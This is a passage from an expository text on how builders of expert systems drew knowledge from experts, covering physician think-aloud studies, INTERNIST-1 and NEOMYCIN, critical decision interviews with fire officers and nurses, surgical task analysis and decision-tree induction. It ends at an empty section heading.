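To justify watching people work, we would need evidence that it reveals things interviews miss and that programs that include those things make fewer mistakes. Suchman provides some evidence of the first kind. Before the filmed study, she looked into complaints that an earlier version of the copier, without the help system, was too complicated. The complaints were vague and puzzled the designers. She watched new users in offices for about 20 hours and could see that they were confused, but she was just as confused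 herself. She concluded that she needed video that she and her colleagues could replay. Neither she nor Forsythe compared a program built from interviews with one built from observation, so it remains a reasonable guess that observation improves the finished program.

Watching the specialist can't settle whether she has inner rules, since something else could produce the same movements. A better test would compare a model that uses rules with one that learns from examples without them, to see which better predicts her mistakes and hesitations on unfamiliar pumps. Even if one model clearly predicted them better, that would show only that it describes her better, for the reason Clancey gave.

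In the pump room, the engineer might see her glance at the grease fitting before she touches the housing, and ask her about it right then. But he can only see the faults that occur while he is there, and he may wait weeks for a blocked inlet.

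## Physicians' diagnostic protocols and medical expert systems

Researchers studying physicians can hire an actor to play the patient instead of waiting weeks for an interesting case. In the 1970s, several groups recorded physicians working on such simulated cases, and the builders of medical expert systems drew on the groups' findings. The protocols showed a good deal about when physicians think of possible diagnoses, but very little about why they think of a particular one.

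### Early hypotheses

For *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka had physicians examine actors trained to play patients. The physicians thought aloud as they worked, then watched themselves on video and said what they had been thinking. They thought of possible diagnoses while they still knew very little about the patient, instead of collecting all the facts first. They kept only a few diagnoses in mind at a time and asked questions to test them. Elstein's team thought this turned an open question about what was wrong into a much easier choice between a few illnesses. It also eased the load on memory, because a physician could attach each new finding to a diagnosis.

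A physician who diagnosed one patient well might do badly with the next, which suggests that knowledge of the particular illness mattered more than general diagnostic skill. Sprafka had already found something similar in her dissertation, *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization on Certain Aspects of Medical Problem Solving* (1973). How early people thought of their first hypothesis, and how many they thought of, made little difference. Forming hypotheses early may therefore be typical of physicians without making them better at diagnosis.

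In a similar study published in 1978, Jerome Kassirer and Anthony Gorry tape-recorded experienced physicians taking a history from a simulated patient. Their main finding, which Pople quotes in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* (1982), was that physicians formed one or more working hypotheses from a few facts. The physicians then used their idea of the suspected disease to decide what to ask next.

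Kassirer later criticized Elstein's team for relying on what physicians said while watching videos of their own interviews. A physician who sees himself asking about chest pain can infer that he must have suspected the heart, as could anyone else watching, so he might report a hypothesis he didn't have at the time. This is a good reason to doubt the details of those reports. But Kassirer and Gorry found the same general pattern in what physicians said during the interview, so watching the video probably didn't create it.

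### The Present Illness Program and INTERNIST-1

Kassirer and Gorry also helped to build one of the first programs based on studies of physicians. *Towards the Simulation of Clinical Cognition* (Pauker, Gorry and colleagues, 1976) describes the Present Illness Program, which took the history of a patient with edema, or swelling caused by excess fluid. The group wrote the program from their observations of clinicians, compared its questions with those their own clinicians asked, and revised it until the two were much alike. The program appeared two years before Kassirer and Gorry's article, so the published protocols confirmed an idea that the group had already programmed. Since the group's own clinicians set the standard, the resemblance is weak evidence about how other physicians think.

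INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosing diseases throughout internal medicine, was more directly connected to protocol analysis. Its programmer, Harry Pople, had earned his doctorate under Allen Newell and worked closely with Herbert Simon. According to *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010), Pople analyzed what Jack Myers, a celebrated diagnostician at the University of Pittsburgh, said as he thought aloud about difficult cases. The first version of the program searched a network of causes, based on Myers's knowledge, for a single explanation of all the findings. Search time grew exponentially with the number of findings, and the search could go on indefinitely if a patient had two diseases or one irrelevant symptom. The group abandoned this version after a year.

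Myers may have described his thinking accurately. A protocol can include the causes a physician considers without showing how he avoids considering thousands of others.

For the second version, Myers turned to medical journals, even though he had a photographic memory and the usual practice was to interview the expert. His team listed a finding under a disease only if two separate groups had reported it in patients they had seen themselves. Preparing one disease took two to four weeks of full-time reading. The journals also gave the frequency of each finding in the disease, but they seldom gave its evoking strength, a number for how strongly the finding should make a physician think of the disease. Myers and other senior clinicians mostly supplied that number from their own judgment.

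Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, explain how the program turned these numbers into a score. Suppose a jaundiced patient has a history of alcoholism and a tender upper right abdomen but has not been vomiting. For alcoholic hepatitis, the score would include these points:

| Finding | Number stored for the disease | Main source of the number | Points |
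|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic alcoholism | Evoking strength 2 of 5 | Clinicians' judgment | +10 |
| Tender upper right abdomen | Evoking strength 2 of 5 | Clinicians' judgment | +10 |
| Jaundice | Evoking strength 1 of 5 | Clinicians' judgment | +4 |
| No recent vomiting | Frequency 4 of 5 | Published cases | −15 |
| Total | | | +9 |

The program also subtracted points for findings that the disease did not explain. It then compared the leading disease with its competitors. Two diseases counted as competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. The program accepted the leading disease if it had no competitors or was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one. Otherwise it asked more questions, chosen to support the leading disease, eliminate competitors or distinguish between a few close ones.

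Pople said that observing experts had inspired this focus on a small set of competing diagnoses, but the designers chose the points and the rule for finding competitors. They acknowledged that the program's lists of competitors would not always resemble a physician's. Evoking strengths also describe diseases rather than anyone's thinking, so physicians' modest insight into their own weights is no reason to distrust these values, though physicians could still be wrong about the diseases.

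### NEOMYCIN's separate strategy

To teach students with MYCIN's knowledge, William Clancey and Reed Letsinger needed a program that imitated physicians more closely than MYCIN did. MYCIN asked a question only when it needed the answer for a rule it was testing. *NEOMYCIN* reports that experts' protocols on the same cases showed them working differently. Clancey and Letsinger therefore gave their new program a changing list of suspected diagnoses, citing the studies by Elstein's team and by Kassirer and Gorry.

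Some of NEOMYCIN's rules put a disease on its list as soon as a suggestive finding appeared. For example, a physician who hears that a patient has a stiff neck may think of meningitis and ask about headaches, and one of the program's rules did the same. In a sample case, the user reported that a four-year-old boy had double vision. The program classified this as a neurological sign, added meningitis to its list, and asked how long the boy had had such signs. The answer was 13 days, which counted toward chronic rather than acute meningitis.

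A separate set of rules contained the strategy and did not name any disease. Under one of these rules, when two suspected diagnoses differed in some feature, such as how quickly the disease develops, the program asked a question that would distinguish them. A tutoring program could use such a rule to explain to a student why a question was worth asking, which it couldn't do when the strategy was implicit in the order of MYCIN's conditions.

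The protocols were only one reason for this design. MYCIN could start from meningitis because its user already suspected an infection. A program that starts from a headache has too many possible diseases to check one by one, so it would need a way to narrow them down even if nobody had studied physicians. The sample case came from a simple version with only one or two rules for most diagnoses. It shows that the strategy could run, but not how well the program diagnosed patients or taught students.

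### From one physician's explanation to a simulation

In *Causal Reasoning in Medicine*, Kuipers and Kassirer (1984) used a protocol to decide what form a program's knowledge should take. They gave physicians and medical students a one-page description of a patient with nephrotic syndrome, in which a damaged kidney leaks protein into the urine. Patients usually swell as fluid collects in their tissues, but this patient had gone on a low-salt diet and had not swollen. The participants first thought aloud about the diagnosis and then answered probing questions. The article analyzes only one participant, a second-year resident. Kuipers and Kassirer expected residents to be easier to study than senior specialists, who might see the answer immediately.

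The resident correctly explained how losing protein leads to swelling. Pressure in the small blood vessels pushes fluid out into the tissues, while protein in the blood draws it back. When albumin, a blood protein, is very low, this pull weakens and it becomes "easier for the fluid to go out".

Kuipers and Kassirer first listed what the resident referred to: two substances (protein and fluid), two places (blood vessels and tissues), and several concentrations, pressures and flows. They then identified five causal statements. Four described how the mechanism is arranged (for example, protein in the blood draws fluid in from the tissues), and the fifth described what happens when the protein level falls.

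To turn these statements into a model that a computer could run, they added detail from a physiology textbook. In simplified form, the central relationships are:

Flow out = f(net pressure pushing fluid out)

Flow back = g(net pull of protein in the blood)

Rate of change of fluid in the tissues = flow out − flow back

The functions f and g are unknown, except that each flow increases as the pressure or pull behind it increases. The resident had described quantities as "low" and "decreased" without giving numbers, and the model could work with such descriptions. But nothing in the excerpt corresponded to the third equation, which Kuipers and Kassirer added because the program could not predict anything without it. For the same reason, they had to distinguish a quantity that is low from one that is falling, which is hard to do from the transcript alone.

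The simulation starts by setting the amount of protein in the blood below normal and keeping it there.

| State | Fluid in the blood | Fluid in the tissues | Net flow out of the blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Normal and steady | Normal and steady | None |
| 1 | Normal but falling | Normal but rising | Outward, slowing |
| 2 | Below normal and falling | Above normal and rising | Outward, slowing |
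| 3 | Below normal and steady | Above normal and steady | None |

The flow stops because, as the blood loses fluid, its pressure drops and its remaining protein becomes more concentrated. This shift alone usually causes no visible swelling. But the kidney responds to the low blood volume by retaining salt and water, much of which also ends up in the tissues. The patient on the low-salt diet had too little salt to retain.

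The resident's statement about low albumin covered only state 1 of the simulation. Kuipers and Kassirer suggested that the rest is hard to put into words and that a good explanation can leave it out. The transcript fits that account, but it also fits one in which the resident learned the explanation at medical school and never simulated anything.

The passage also explains a mechanism, which Ericsson and Simon would place at Level 3. The patient's other signs and laboratory results were enough for a clear diagnosis, so the resident could have made it without thinking about pressures. The protocol is therefore good evidence of what the resident knew, but not of how the resident reached the diagnosis. That was enough for Kuipers and Kassirer, whose main purpose was to find a suitable way to represent such knowledge. They suggested that builders might now fill in the content directly from the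 scientific literature.

### Physicians who seemed to reason forward

In 1986 Vimla Patel and Guy Groen reported a result that seemed to conflict with the earlier studies. They had seven cardiologists read a case of acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining and valves, and then explain the process behind the patient's illness. Patel and Groen divided each explanation into simple statements and traced the links between them. The cardiologists who had diagnosed the case correctly appeared to reason only forward, from the findings to the diagnosis. Those who had diagnosed it incorrectly also reasoned backward, starting from a hypothesis and looking for findings that fitted it.

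The physicians in the earlier studies had also worked from hypotheses, but they had to ask for each fact and so needed some idea of what to look for. The cardiologists had all the facts in front of them.

The timing of the report could also produce the difference. A cardiologist who has already solved the case can leave out the hypotheses she rejected and arrange the findings to lead directly to the answer. One who is still unsure can't arrange them this way, so her explanation will include more of her hypotheses. The two groups could therefore have given these explanations even if both had started from hypotheses. Think-aloud reports collected while they read the case would be a better test, though these might still miss hypotheses they considered only briefly.

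Patel, Arocha and Groen later asked cardiologists, psychiatrists and surgeons to explain cases inside and outside their specialties. The physicians reasoned forward about the familiar parts of a case. They either ignored the unfamiliar or uncertain parts or reasoned backward to explain them. In *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, Elstein and Schwartz (2002) similarly argue that physicians recognize the pattern in easy cases and systematically test hypotheses in difficult ones, and that a physician's experience determines which cases are easy.

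Protocols may reveal least about the cases that experts handle best. In a doctoral dissertation, Allal found that physicians' first ideas about a problem seemed to come mainly from direct association rather than a deliberate search. As Ericsson and Simon's model would predict, a transcript can then record the idea without recording what prompted it. The builders of INTERNIST-1 and NEOMYCIN had to supply those associations themselves. INTERNIST-1 stored them as evoking strengths, which rate how strongly a finding suggests a disease, and NEOMYCIN stored them as rules linking symptoms to diseases.

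### Coding the same words twice

Even when physicians say what they are thinking, researchers may disagree about what the transcript contains. In a 1990 study, Joseph and Patel had four endocrinologists and five cardiologists read about a patient with a severe thyroid disorder, one piece of information at a time. Joseph and Patel concluded that the endocrinologists, the experts on this disorder, reached the parts of the diagnosis earlier and then narrowed their search, while the cardiologists kept adding new possibilities.

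Elstein, Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1991), in *Diagnostic Reasoning of High- and Low-Domain Knowledge Clinicians*, recoded eight of the nine protocols using their own methods. They agreed that the endocrinologists connected findings to diagnoses more often. But they found that both groups considered similar numbers of new diagnoses and kept introducing them until the end. They also found no meaningful difference in accuracy. All eight physicians recognized the thyroid deficiency and its dangerous progression, and two in each group identified the underlying autoimmune disease.

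Joseph and Patel had also reported that the cardiologists paid more attention to incorrect diagnoses. In the second analysis, 82 percent of the endocrinologists' statements linking findings to diagnoses concerned a correct part of the diagnosis, compared with 76 percent of the cardiologists'. Elstein and colleagues did not consider this a meaningful difference. With only four people in each group, the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

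The second analysis isn't necessarily the right one. Only one person applied each of its coding schemes, and its finding that experts kept generating hypotheses agreed with Elstein's earlier theory. But the disagreement between the analyses is a serious problem for anyone programming an expert's strategy, because a program based on the first analysis would narrow its search sooner. Elstein and colleagues pointed out that research teams often used coding schemes that no other team adopted, and that the work took so long that samples were always small. Joseph and Patel also went beyond ordinary think-aloud instructions by asking the physicians to discuss the role and importance of each piece of information, which may have encouraged them to justify their conclusions.

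### Whether imitating physicians improved diagnosis

INTERNIST-1 provides the best evidence that a program modeled partly on physicians could diagnose difficult cases. Miller and colleagues tested it on 19 published hospital cases with a total of 43 major diagnoses. The program identified 25, the hospital's clinicians identified 28, and the experts who discussed the cases for publication identified 35. The program also named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, and each group of physicians named 13. The researchers had excluded 23 other cases because the program had no information on at least one of the diseases, so it would have done worse on an unselected set. The researchers considered the program too unreliable for clinical use.

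The test can't show whether imitating physicians helped, because it didn't include a program with the same medical knowledge and a different strategy. In a study Pople describes, Sherman came closer to such a comparison by giving two diagnostic methods the same information about birth defects and testing them on 35 cases. One method, patterned on the Present Illness Program, accepted a diagnosis when its score passed a fixed threshold. The other, patterned on INTERNIST-1, accepted the leading diagnosis when it was far enough ahead of the next one. The first method found the correct diagnosis in 30 cases and the second in 34, a difference that could have been due to chance.

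Pople took the result as tentative support for choosing between competing diagnoses, as he believed physicians do. But the builders of both original programs had studied physicians, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether studying physicians is worthwhile. Statistical programs that were not designed to imitate physicians had also worked well in narrow areas such as abdominal pain. Pople reported that specialized programs, "whatever their basis", generally matched experienced clinicians.

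He thought the harder task was working out which diagnoses to consider, and that experts stand out by noticing what information is missing. If he was right, the artificial cases in these studies may have left out part of the skill. Kuipers and Kassirer defended written cases because physicians often discuss patients in this way. But whoever writes the summary has already chosen the facts, so the physician has less opportunity to notice what is missing. When actors play the patients, the physician decides what to ask, but actors can't reproduce many physical signs of disease.

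A builder might also choose not to copy everything physicians do. Pople warned that people tend to hold on to their first view of a problem, sometimes despite overwhelming evidence against it, and that a physician may dismiss an important finding because it doesn't fit. A program meant only to diagnose patients would be better without this habit, but a tutoring program like NEOMYCIN has more use for a model of it, because a teacher needs to recognize when a student makes the same mistake.

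## Asking experts about specific incidents

A physician who examines an actor playing a patient shows how she handles an invented case. An interviewer can instead ask her about a real case she has already handled. He can't control the facts of that case, but they include whatever a summary or an actor's script would leave out.

Both theories of verbal report suggest that asking a clinician about a particular case should work better than asking how she diagnoses patients in general. According to both, she can report what she remembers noticing, and a particular case gives her something to remember. She could answer the general question without remembering any patient.

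### Flanagan's technique

The psychologist John Flanagan developed a way of collecting memories of specific incidents in a United States Army Air Forces program for selecting aircrews during the Second World War. Investigators asked people to describe occasions when someone had done a job notably well or badly, instead of asking for opinions about what the job required. In one study, pilots described a time when they had become disoriented in the air, and what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on.

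Flanagan (1954) argued in *The critical incident technique* that a full and precise account is usually accurate, and that a vague one suggests the person doesn't remember the incident well. Detail is a reasonable sign of accuracy when people describe events, partly because an investigator can check the details, but it is a poor sign when they describe their reasons. The people in Johansson's experiments explained choices they had never made in as much detail as their real ones.

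### The critical decision method

In the 1980s Gary Klein and his colleagues adapted Flanagan's technique to study how fire officers make decisions under time pressure, and called the result the critical decision method. It is one of a family of methods called cognitive task analysis, for identifying the judgments, cues and goals behind skilled work.

Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, explain why the method concentrates on unusual incidents. Experts handle routine cases so automatically that they have little to say about them, and they are novices when a problem is entirely new. Klein and MacGregor wanted incidents in between, which the expert handled well only because of experience. They could not collect think-aloud reports of these incidents because they could not schedule unusual fires and officers were usually unwilling to think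 aloud during them.

The interview takes about two hours. The officer first picks a recent incident that was hard to command, preferably from the last three months. Mistakes are welcome because they show what knowledge was missing. He then tells the whole story with as few interruptions as possible, so that the interviewer hears what the officer emphasizes before introducing any other emphasis.

Next they build a timeline of what happened and what the officer knew at each point, often using a map he draws. The order of events matters more than the exact times, and the interviewer can check some of the timeline against the fire department's report. Going back over the story also helps the officer remember. Klein and MacGregor cite research showing that eyewitnesses recall more accurately when they go through an event from more than one point in time.

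The interviewer then goes through the decisions one by one, asking what the officer was trying to achieve, what information he had and where it came from, how far he trusted it, and what else he considered doing. The interviewer looks especially for moments when new information changed the officer's understanding of the fire. Finally, he asks hypothetical questions, such as what a less experienced officer would have done, or what would have happened if the officer had not given a certain order.

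### From a story to a list of cues

One officer, a chief, described a tanker truck that had overturned on a highway ramp during the morning rush hour. It was carrying a full load of jet fuel and was on fire, with a second tanker about fifty feet behind it. The chief had never fought a tanker fire before. The fire had happened 18 months before he described it, well over the preferred limit of three months.

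Klein and MacGregor print the interviewers' written account. The table separates part of it into what the chief could have remembered and what he or the interviewers might have worked out afterwards.

| What he saw or heard (memory) | What he did or felt (memory) | The link between them (possibly inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Black smoke some way from the address he had been given | Drove toward the smoke | The fire was where the smoke was |
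| The tanker on its side, split lengthwise | Felt relieved | It was less likely to explode than if it had broken in half |
| The driver saying that the truck was full of jet fuel | Called for a foam unit | None given |
| An intense fire, burning straight up | Kept his crews back until streams of water protected them | The fire would not spread much, but other pockets of fuel could explode |
| A storm sewer behind him bursting into flame | Called another alarm and gave the next chief the sewers | Fuel had reached the sewers, and he could not manage both problems |

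The first column is the start of a cue list, which Klein and MacGregor call a critical cue inventory. An engineer could use it without deciding whether the third column is accurate. The chief may well have thought about explosions as he got out of his car, but he could also have remembered only the relief and explained it with something he knew about tankers. If an interviewer had asked what he would have done with a truck that had broken in half, his answer would have been entirely inferred, because he never faced one, though it could still have made a good rule.

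Analysts also infer whether new information made the officer's goals more specific or replaced them. The sewer fire could count as either, because the chief went on fighting the tanker fire but also needed a second commander. Klein and MacGregor acknowledge that this stage of the analysis is largely inferential. A second person could code the same transcript to test whether the categories are clear enough to apply consistently, but agreement between the two coders would not be evidence that the chief remembered the fire correctly.

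The same caution applies to the main theory Klein's group drew from these interviews. Officers rarely reported considering more than one option, so Klein and MacGregor concluded that experts recognize a situation as typical, which brings a typical response to mind, and consider another only if the first won't work. The theory resembles Simon's account of intuition and may be right. But an officer who weighed two options for a second could easily have forgotten the rejected one by the time of the interview, so these reports can't establish how rarely experts compare options.

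Builders could learn things from the stories that had little to do with rules. One sponsor was thinking of building an expert system to do the work of data analysts. After reading short accounts of how the analysts had handled particular problems, the sponsor understood the work better and abandoned the project.

### Signs of infection in newborns

The method's best-known result came from neonatal intensive care nurses, who sometimes sense that a premature baby is developing an infection before any test confirms it. In a 1993 study, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter asked experienced nurses about particular babies they had been right about. The nurses had used 70 different signs, and 25 of them were missing from the medical and nursing literature of the time. They included changes in muscle tone and eyes that looked "sick".

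The nurses could not have learned those 25 signs from published work, which makes it harder to argue that they were reciting their training, though they may have picked up some signs from colleagues. The result also doesn't show that all the signs were valid, because the nurses were describing babies they already knew had been infected, and a limp baby with dull eyes might be tired. To test the signs, researchers would have to record them in many babies before the test results came back, then compare the infected babies with the healthy ones.

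A follow-up study, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995), covered more hospitals, with interviews of nurses at three of them. Fourteen nurses had at least five years' experience in neonatal intensive care, and their managers had named them as experts in assessing patients. Five others had one to three years' experience. Comparing the groups can help to separate signs that nurses learn on the job from signs that any trained nurse would mention. The comparison depends on the managers having picked the right people, though, and Klein and MacGregor warn that rank and years of service are not always good guides to skill.

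Hospitals still use such interviews. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) describes a project to teach nursing students to recognize sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers used critical decision interviews to write realistic scenarios, then had a panel of sepsis leaders agree on what the course should contain and how to teach it. Such a panel can catch one nurse's odd habit, but its members may all share a mistaken belief about a sign of sepsis.

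### How much surgeons leave out

Richard Clark and his colleagues at the University of Southern California tried to measure how much experts omit when they describe a procedure without help. They thought practice had made the missing steps automatic.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examined how three surgeons taught cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Researchers compared transcripts of the lessons with a list of 46 steps that they treated as complete.

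| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average number omitted | Share omitted, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

The surgeons explained how to perform an action, rather than just naming it, for only 13 percent of the 27 actions. When the researchers later interviewed them, the same surgeons described an average of 20 of the 46 steps before any prompting and 31 after it. The prompts probably helped, but they always came second, so the surgeons may have thought of some of the extra steps because they had more time. The averages are also rough because they come from only three surgeons.

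These percentages depend on the list of 46 steps, which no surgeon had produced alone. The researchers recruited three more surgeons and used cognitive task analysis to create the list, which they called a gold standard. *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) describes how the group built such a standard for the same operation. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about its goal, equipment, actions and decisions. Each surgeon corrected the write-up of their own interview, the researchers merged the six versions into one, and all six surgeons reviewed the result.

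Merging experts' lists of steps into one standard can exaggerate how much each expert forgot. Suppose three surgeons each name 30 steps. If they name the same 30, the merged list has 30 steps and nobody has omitted any. If they share 20 steps and each adds ten that the others don't mention, the merged list has 50 and each surgeon has omitted 40 percent of it. The others may have forgotten some of those added steps, but some may be matters of personal technique or come from one surgeon describing as two steps what a colleague calls one. This could be why even the prompted surgeons in the 2014 study fell a third short of the standard.

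The figures may also be inflated because the researchers scored the lessons from transcripts, so a surgeon who showed a step without describing it would have counted as leaving it out. But a standard made from interviews can't include anything that none of the surgeons managed to say, so the true omissions could also be larger. Filming the surgeons' operations would give a standard for the actions that didn't depend on the surgeons' words.

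Another of the group's figures is easy to misread. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) compared three ways of getting surgeons to describe how to place a shunt in the femoral artery, the main artery of the thigh. They found that descriptions from cognitive task analysis were about 70 percent more complete than the surgeons' unaided ones. If the fuller description had 100 steps, the unaided one would have about 59 (100 ÷ 1.7), so the surgeons would have left out about 41 percent. Other writers have since misreported the finding as surgeons leaving out almost 70 percent of what a novice needs.

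The omissions still matter, because a trainee has to make all five decisions on the list, and lessons mentioned on average between one and two of them.

### Objections and the checks that meet them

Knowing how an incident ended may change how an expert remembers it. When the chief was interviewed, he knew that the tanker had not exploded. If it had, he might have remembered fear instead of relief. Researchers can address this problem by comparing the account with something recorded before anyone knew the outcome. A tape of the chief's radio calls could confirm when he asked for foam and what he knew by then, but not whether he felt relief.

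Experts may also fill gaps in their memories with what usually happens. Klein and MacGregor thought that officers remembered critical incidents quite well after a year or more, because such events are vivid and people keep thinking and talking about them. But an expert who has often retold a story may be remembering the last telling rather than the incident itself. An interviewer can find out which details change by asking for the story again some months later. A detail that stays the same may still be a repeated mistake, so only logs, recordings or other witnesses can show that it is accurate.

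Klein and MacGregor recognized that people recall vivid and recent events more easily than ordinary ones. A program built from a pump specialist's best stories would cover disasters well but might diagnose them too often. An engineer can correct for this by also asking about cases picked at random from the maintenance records, including false alarms. The specialist may remember little about an ordinary pump, but the records would at least show how often each sign was a false alarm.

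It is harder to keep the interviewer's own questions from distorting the answers. Klein and MacGregor warn about "why" questions, yet their interview guide includes questions about how the officer chose an option and what rule he was following, which encourage a Level 3 report. An interviewer can limit this effect by marking what the officer said in his first, uninterrupted telling and treating later answers with more suspicion. The interviewer can also describe the fire to another officer and ask the same questions, a version of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers.

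A question can also limit what an expert mentions. According to research that Klein and MacGregor cite, people who are given a framework to help them remember the parts of a problem tend to overestimate how complete it is. A fire officer who has answered questions about smoke, structure and weather may believe he has covered everything, and only new fires can reveal a cue that the interviewer didn't ask about.

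### Whether the results improve training

If trainees who were taught the extra steps performed better, that would be evidence that the steps are worth knowing, regardless of how the experts came up with them. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical residents to learn the airway operation from either the usual lecture or one based on the merged list. Both groups saw a demonstration and practiced on a model. Five surgeons who did not know which lecture each trainee had received then scored the trainees on a 19-point checklist.

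Trainees taught from the merged list averaged 17.75 points and the others averaged 15.14, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The groups did not differ reliably on a written test of the same procedure. The group taught from the list also felt more confident, but the paper reports those ratings for groups of 10 and 21, which don't match the 12 and 14 people in the trial, so that result deserves less weight.

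The researchers based the lecture and the checklist on the same interviews. One group of trainees had therefore learned from the document that the examiners used to score them, and had practiced with a printed aid based on it. Their teacher was also one of the surgeons interviewed for the checklist. So the trial shows that trainees learn more of a checklist when someone teaches them from it, but not whether the teaching made them safer with a patient who couldn't breathe.

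Later trials have been larger, but in many of them the groups differed in more than the content they were taught. *Cognitive Training in Orthopaedic Surgery* reviews six randomized trials with 213 participants, more than half of them medical students. In one, 100 students learned a wrist operation from either an interactive phone app based on cognitive task analysis or a video lecture. The app group averaged 89.3 percent on a multiple-choice test and the lecture group 75.6 percent. The app group may have learned more because the app was interactive, rather than because its content came from cognitive task analysis. In another trial, 16 residents either used a web-based tool to prepare for a simulated knee operation or received no additional material, so the group with the tool also had more to study.

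A meta-analysis across different fields found that trainees taught from cognitive task analysis did better than those taught in other ways by an average of 0.87 standard deviations. This large effect came from relatively few studies and varied a great deal with the method and the setting. In *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021) searched for studies that measured novices' knowledge of a procedure or their technical performance. Neither outcome shows how patients fare, and Campbell and colleagues had already called for trials that counted complications and timed real operations.

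## Learning rules from cases the expert has classified

An expert interviewed about an incident still has to put her knowledge into words, which she may find much harder than using it. A pump specialist who can't say exactly when a bearing needs replacing can still examine a hundred bearings and label each one "replace" or "keep". In rule induction, an algorithm derives decision rules from such labeled cases, so the expert doesn't have to state the rules herself.

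The computer scientist Donald Michie made this case in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985). He wrote that engineers had been interviewing experts for nearly ten years, yet only a handful of expert systems earned money. Tests in his Edinburgh laboratory had convinced him that the more complex a skill is, the less of it an expert can state. But he noticed that experts usually teach apprentices through a carefully ordered series of examples rather than by reciting rules, and he thought a computer could learn the same way.

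### How ID3 builds a decision tree

Ross Quinlan wrote the induction program ID3 after Michie set a hard chess problem for a class at Stanford in 1978. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, explains how it turns labeled cases into a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a conclusion. The questions are about attributes, which are the properties used to describe every case. In this invented example, the specialist has labeled eight bearings:

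| Bearing | Noisy? | Hot? | Greased today? | Her label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Replace |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Replace |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Replace |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | Replace |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| 6 | Yes | No | No | Keep |
| 7 | No | No | No | Keep |
| 8 | No | No | No | Keep |

ID3 first asks about the attribute that most reduces uncertainty about the label. It measures uncertainty as entropy. If p is the share of a group labeled "replace" and q the share labeled "keep", then:

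Entropy = −p log₂ p − q log₂ q

Entropy is 0 when every bearing in the group has the same label and 1 when the labels are evenly divided, as they are here. To evaluate an attribute, ID3 splits the bearings by it and calculates the average entropy of the resulting groups, weighted by their size. The attribute's gain is the original entropy minus this average.

For heat, the five hot bearings have an entropy of .72 and the three cool ones have an entropy of 0. The weighted average is 5/8 × .72, or .45, so the gain is .55.

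| Attribute | If yes (replace, keep) | If no (replace, keep) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | .19 |
| Hot | 4, 1 | 0, 3 | .55 |
| Greased today | 0, 1 | 4, 3 | .14 |

ID3 therefore asks about heat first. All the cool bearings are labeled "keep", so that branch is finished. For the five hot bearings, noise would now gain .32 and grease .72, which removes all the remaining uncertainty. The finished tree amounts to three rules:

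1. If the bearing is cool, keep it.
2. If it is hot and somebody greased it today, keep it.
3. If it is hot and nobody greased it today, replace it.

These rules classify all eight bearings correctly, but they are useful only if they also work on new ones. Quinlan tested this with 715 distinct descriptions of chess positions. Trees built from a random fifth of them classified over 84 percent of the others correctly, whereas always guessing the more common class would have been right about 65 percent of the time.

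### The soybean study

Michalski and Chilausky (1980), in *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples*, compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases, one induced from examples and the other stated by experts. Marion Edwards, a lecturer who later reanalyzed the data, describes the study in notes reproduced in Bloedorn's *Soybean data explanation* (1992). It covered 15 diseases and described each plant by 35 attributes, such as the time of year, the rainfall and the color of any stem canker. An induction program called AQ11 learned its rules from 290 cases, and the researchers tested both sets of rules on 340 others.

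To get the experts' rules, the researchers had plant pathologists describe how they made each diagnosis, then translated the descriptions into a formal notation. Michalski, Davis and colleagues explain the notation in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (1983). The program gave each disease a score from 0 to 1 for how well its rule matched the plant. The disease with the highest score was the program's first choice, and any other within .2 of it was an alternative. They report these results for 340 cases:

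| | Pathologists' rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease was the first choice or an alternative | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Alternatives per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The 96.9 percent for the pathologists' rules understates the gap between them and the induced rules, because it counts a case as correct if the right disease appeared anywhere among several. When only the first choice counts, the pathologists' rules got about 96 of the 340 cases wrong and the induced rules about 8. Plant pathologists had also supplied the diagnoses, so the rules they stated often failed to reproduce their own profession's decisions.

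Michie gives different figures, from a 1976 report on 19 diseases and 376 test cases. The rules stated by Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist, were 83 percent accurate, while the induced rules misdiagnosed only one plant. Jacobsen then worked hard to improve his rules with the computer's help and raised their accuracy to 93 percent, which closed more than half the gap with the induced rules. He later adopted the induced rules for his own reference.

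### Whether the comparison was fair

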